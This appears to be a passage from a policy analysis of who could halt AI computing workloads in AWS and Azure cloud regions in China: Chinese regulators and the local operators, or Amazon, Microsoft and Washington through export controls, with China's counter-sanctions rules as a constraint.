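Suppose a Chinese company uses 300 AI servers in the AWS Beijing region and 100 in Ningxia. It also has a copy of its AI service on AWS in Singapore. The company and the order are invented, and the steps are inferred from the contracts and technical arrangements above.

MIIT orders Sinnet to stop the company's AI work. Sinnet finds the account through the business licence the company supplied when it registered. If each server has eight AI chips, the bills show 2,400 chips, or 57,600 chip-hours a day. Sinnet can tell from this that it is the work MIIT means, without examining the model.

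Sinnet then has to choose a method. Suspending the company's account would also cut it off from its customer database, which is on ordinary servers in the Beijing region under the same account. If MIIT wants only the AI work to stop, Sinnet can shut down the 300 servers one by one through the control plane and then block the company from restarting them. Blocking the servers' internet traffic would be quicker to reverse, but any training on them could continue.

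If the servers are training a model and saved their last checkpoint an hour before the halt, the company loses up to 300 server-hours of work. The checkpoint should survive if it is on separate storage and Sinnet does not delete it.

The 100 servers in Ningxia keep running, because Sinnet does not operate them. If Sinnet has suspended the account, NWCD's contract permits NWCD to suspend it too, but does not oblige it to. If Sinnet has only stopped the servers, NWCD cannot rely on that clause. MIIT would have to send NWCD a separate order to be sure of stopping these servers, which are the remaining quarter of the company's AI servers on the mainland.

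The copy in Singapore would keep running, because the company manages it through a separate global account that neither Sinnet nor NWCD can access. Cutting the company's private line to Singapore would interrupt traffic between the two countries but would not turn off a server there. If MIIT also wanted that copy stopped, its most direct option would be to order the company to shut it down.

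## What the foreign companies and Washington could stop or refuse

Amazon and Microsoft cannot block a Chinese order to halt workloads if their licensed operators can carry it out alone. They could withdraw their technology, and the US government could force them to. Withdrawal would probably weaken a whole cloud region over weeks or months, while an operator can immediately suspend a single customer. Chinese officials can punish companies that cut off Chinese partners to obey a foreign government. In May 2026 they used two of their rules against foreign orders for the first time.

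### Refusing to help with a halt

If the police asked Sinnet to suspend a customer, Sinnet could do so before anyone at Amazon heard about it. Their agreement is not public and might require Sinnet to consult Amazon first, but Sinnet could hardly cite a private contract as a reason to disobey the police.

A refusal by Amazon would matter more if Sinnet needed Amazon's engineers, for example to withdraw a single AI product. Officials might then tell Sinnet to suspend every customer that used the product, which would make the halt wider than if Amazon had cooperated.

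The companies could also protest, as American trade groups did over parts of MIIT's draft cloud notice in 2016, but a halt order might be secret and take effect the same day.

The last option is to leave China, as Google did in 2010 over censorship and cyberattacks. According to Stanciuc, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting. Leaving would be an odd response to a halt order, because it would endanger every other customer's service too.

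Resistance could also be expensive. Microsoft earned 1.5% of its revenue in China in 2024, or about $3.7 billion. Apple sells far more there and relies on Chinese factories. All three companies have subsidiaries and employees in the country that Chinese officials can investigate and fine.

### Withdrawing the technology

Amazon and Microsoft could stop sending updates, stop answering support requests or end their Chinese operators' right to use their software. Sinnet can end service under its customer contract if its technology partner leaves, but how long a region could run without that partner is not publicly documented. The times below are guesses based on how large software systems generally work.

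| What the technology provider withdraws | Likely effect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' help | Difficult faults take longer to fix, or stay unfixed | At the first serious fault |
| Software updates | Security flaws stay open and new products stop arriving | Weeks to months |
| Permission to use the software | A legal dispute, with no technical effect unless the software checks for permission | Unknown |
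| Systems the provider runs from abroad | Functions that depend on them fail | Hours to days, if such systems exist |

Because the Chinese regions are separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud, programs already running there would probably continue if Amazon's engineers stopped work.

It is much less certain whether the control plane needs regular contact with Amazon. Cloud systems also use digital certificates, which are files that computers use to prove their identity to one another, and these expire. If Amazon issues the certificates for Beijing, it could stop renewing them, and connections would start to fail unless Sinnet could replace them. Sinnet could try to maintain the software itself, but it would struggle without the source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and edit. Amazon is not known to have given Sinnet any source code.

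Huawei's experience suggests a slow decline. After the United States restricted exports to the Chinese phone maker in May 2019, Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei models. Existing phones kept working, and a temporary US licence allowed updates for more than a year. A cloud region is more complicated than a phone and needs more maintenance, so it would probably deteriorate faster.

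Withdrawal is therefore a poor way to stop a particular workload. A company with two weeks left in a training run might finish before the region became unreliable, and the decline would also affect online shops hosted in the same buildings. Amazon could target a single workload only if its engineers had administrative permissions in the region, and outsiders do not know whether they do.

Apple could probably act faster, because it could presumably block people's Apple Accounts, and with them iCloud, without GCBD's help.

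### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that it could not reach its own data or use products with fully paid licences.

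Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for temporary email. According to Rediff (2025), the suspension began on Monday, 28 July, and Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the hearing. Microsoft said it was still in discussions with European officials, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

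Nayara withdrew its petition once the services were back, Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, so the court did not have to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to act. Nayara nevertheless described the outcome as a ruling in its favour.

The Nayara case is good evidence that an American company can stop one customer's service very quickly when it runs that service itself. It is weaker evidence about China, where 21Vianet runs Azure and Microsoft may have no way to cut off a customer. Nayara also argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension, so Microsoft may have gone further than it had to because it feared European penalties. Microsoft reversed its decision within days of a lawsuit, and a company that cut off a Chinese partner would face a government with many more ways to apply pressure.

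### What Washington could order

The US government can restrict what Amazon supplies, although it cannot expect Sinnet's staff to follow its instructions. It has this power because US export rules cover American chips, software and technical knowledge even after they leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules.

Sending software abroad has long counted as an export, but letting foreigners use software on an American server usually has not, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Amazon's software runs on Sinnet's machines in Beijing, so Amazon is presumably exporting it, and BIS could require a licence for future versions.

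The simplest way to do that would be to put the operator on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a US licence to receive controlled goods, software or technology. BIS can do this without prior notice or public comment. Amazon was still adding products to both Chinese regions in November 2026, so BIS has probably not listed Sinnet or NWCD.

Listing a parent company might not affect its subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule that extends the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the rule took effect again and BIS listed VNET, Shanghai Blue Cloud might lose access to Microsoft's updates too. That would depend on whether BIS treated Shanghai Blue Cloud as an affiliate, since VNET may control it only by contract.

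The Treasury Department can go further by freezing a foreign company's assets and prohibiting Americans from dealing with it at all, which would also stop payments and advice.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new rule on Chinese companies' access to cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

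According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips, or related software and technology, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

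BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator could not avoid the rule by spreading chips across connected sites.

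Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule could restrict a data centre's future supplies, but it does not order anyone to switch off a server.

The rule applies worldwide, so its wording can cover data centres in China, but it probably changes little for the AWS regions there. Amazon added servers with A10G chips in 2024, when the United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so those chips are probably too weak for the rule to cover. The rule matters much more for Chinese companies that rent powerful chips in places such as Malaysia.

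BIS formally withdrew its January 2025 controls on AI model weights, which it had not enforced since May 2025. Washington would need a new rule to apply such controls to the AI models that Amazon offers through Sinnet.

In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure in Congress, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would help officials find workloads that worry them, but officials would need another law to stop them.

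#### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal demand, even if they store the data abroad. It does not empower anyone to suspend a customer or stop a server.

Even for data, the law is hard to apply to the Chinese regions. Sinnet holds its customers' files, so American investigators would have to show that Amazon controls those files. Chinese law also restricts the transfer of data stored in China to foreign authorities.

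### Chinese rules against foreign orders

Since 2020, China has adopted rules to discourage companies from carrying out foreign sanctions and export controls. The law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that cutting off a Chinese supplier or customer to comply with US export controls could trigger several of these rules at once. The last column below is inferred from what triggers each rule.

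| Chinese rule | What triggers it | Would it cover Amazon cutting off Sinnet? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | A foreign company cuts off or discriminates against Chinese companies without a commercial reason | Probably |
| Blocking Rules (2021) | A foreign law stops Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries | Probably not, since the dealings are between an American and a Chinese company |
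| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Someone carries out a discriminatory foreign measure against Chinese people or companies | Probably |
| Decree 834 (April 2026) | A foreign company interrupts normal dealings and threatens serious harm to China's supply chains | Yes, if officials judge the harm serious enough |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | Someone carries out a foreign measure that China considers improper | Probably, once officials have identified the measure as improper |

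Decree 834 gives officials a lot of discretion. The law firm GvW (2026) points out that it does not define "normal transactions" or "substantial harm". White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* explains that the threat of material harm is enough for them to act, so they would not have to wait for the region to fail.

Under Decree 835, officials must consider whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, according to Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The United States has an obvious connection to an American company's software. But officials must also consider harm to China's security and development interests, and they could decide that the harm matters more.

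#### What the companies would risk

Foreign companies that help carry out an improper measure can end up on a new Malicious Entity List. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists possible consequences including frozen assets, fines, visa refusals and bans on trade, investment or dealings with anyone in China. Officials can extend these measures to companies that a listed company controls. For Apple, a ban on trade would be far more serious than losing iCloud.

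Employees would be at risk too. Regulations that took effect in March 2025 allow officials to bar people from leaving China and to seize intellectual property, according to Morgan Lewis. Decree 835 also refers to criminal liability, but only for conduct that is already a crime under other Chinese laws.

#### How China has used these rules

On 2 May 2026, China's commerce ministry issued the first order under the 2021 Blocking Rules, prohibiting compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of involvement in the Iranian oil trade. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds foreign citizens in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, whatever the parent company's global policy.

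Thirteen days later, the justice ministry used Decree 835 to block cooperation with an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. That case did not involve sanctions, so China is willing to use the decree against foreign orders other than sanctions.

China also added 67 companies and organisations to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024, but it does not always enforce the penalties. As part of a trade deal, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of measures against certain US entities by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That suspension and the American one on affiliates both end around 10 January 2027, so a breakdown in trade talks could bring both sets of restrictions back at the same time.

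China's foreign ministry called the remote-access rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement prohibited companies from complying with the rule.

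### If Beijing said continue and Washington said stop

Suppose BIS believes that a customer in the AWS Beijing region is training an AI model for the Chinese military, so it puts Sinnet on the Entity List and refuses Amazon a licence. China's justice ministry declares the listing improper and orders Amazon's technology subsidiary in Beijing not to comply with it. MIIT tells Sinnet to keep the region running. No such case has happened, and the steps below are inferred from the rules.

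Amazon's headquarters would almost certainly obey BIS and stop sending updates. The Chinese order would forbid the subsidiary to cut Sinnet off, but US export rules also cover transfers of American technology within China. The subsidiary's staff might therefore break US law by helping Sinnet and Chinese law by refusing.

Amazon could ask either government for an exception. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* suggests this option for companies caught between the refinery order and US sanctions. Decree 835 also lets Chinese organisations apply for permission to carry out a foreign measure, and a subsidiary registered in Beijing should qualify. The Chinese government would have little reason to agree if it wanted the cloud region to keep running.

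Sinnet would readily follow an order from its own regulator, and it has the machines and staff to do so. If Amazon ended Sinnet's right to use its software, a Chinese court would be unlikely to make Sinnet stop using it. Officials might seize Amazon's rights to the software in China, though it is unclear whether they could then let Sinnet use it.

Sinnet's customers might also sue. Their contracts give them no rights against Amazon, but the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Decree 835 let Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out a foreign measure. In early 2026, Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company not itself under sanctions, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million after its payment was frozen under US sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Both cases are pending,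 but an earlier claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law ended in a settlement of 99.7 million yuan (about $15 million).

The training run would probably continue, at least at first, so Washington would have damaged the region's future without quickly stopping the work it was concerned about.

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia followed a similar pattern. In September 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, which is Dutch but owned by China's Wingtech. Within days, China banned exports of certain parts from Nexperia's Chinese operations, causing supply problems for European carmakers. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's votes under an administrator. The Dutch minister suspended the government's order in November after progress in talks with China, but the court case continued. Each government could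 block activity on its own territory, but neither could make the company's operations in the other country work normally.

If the Chinese government ordered a halt and Washington ordered the workloads to continue, there would be little conflict, because Washington has no practical way to keep a server in Beijing running.

### How much control dependence gives the foreign side

These arrangements can be read as giving Beijing reliable control, because each service is operated by a Chinese company that cannot risk losing its licence. An American company could complain about a halt but probably could not prevent it.

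On the other reading, Beijing's control is incomplete because the services depend on foreign technology. Even if Beijing orders Sinnet to keep a region running, it cannot make Amazon's engineers in Seattle fix the software. Amazon or Washington could therefore eventually end the service against Beijing's wishes. This reading is more convincing for the newest AI products, which change quickly and probably need the most support.

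For a halt order, the first reading is much more accurate. An operator can halt a chosen customer's workloads the same day, while withdrawal affects every customer and may take months, which gives them time to leave. Nayara replaced its email service within days. An AI workload is harder to move, but a Chinese company with several weeks' warning could probably transfer it to Alibaba or another domestic cloud and continue the work without the American technology.
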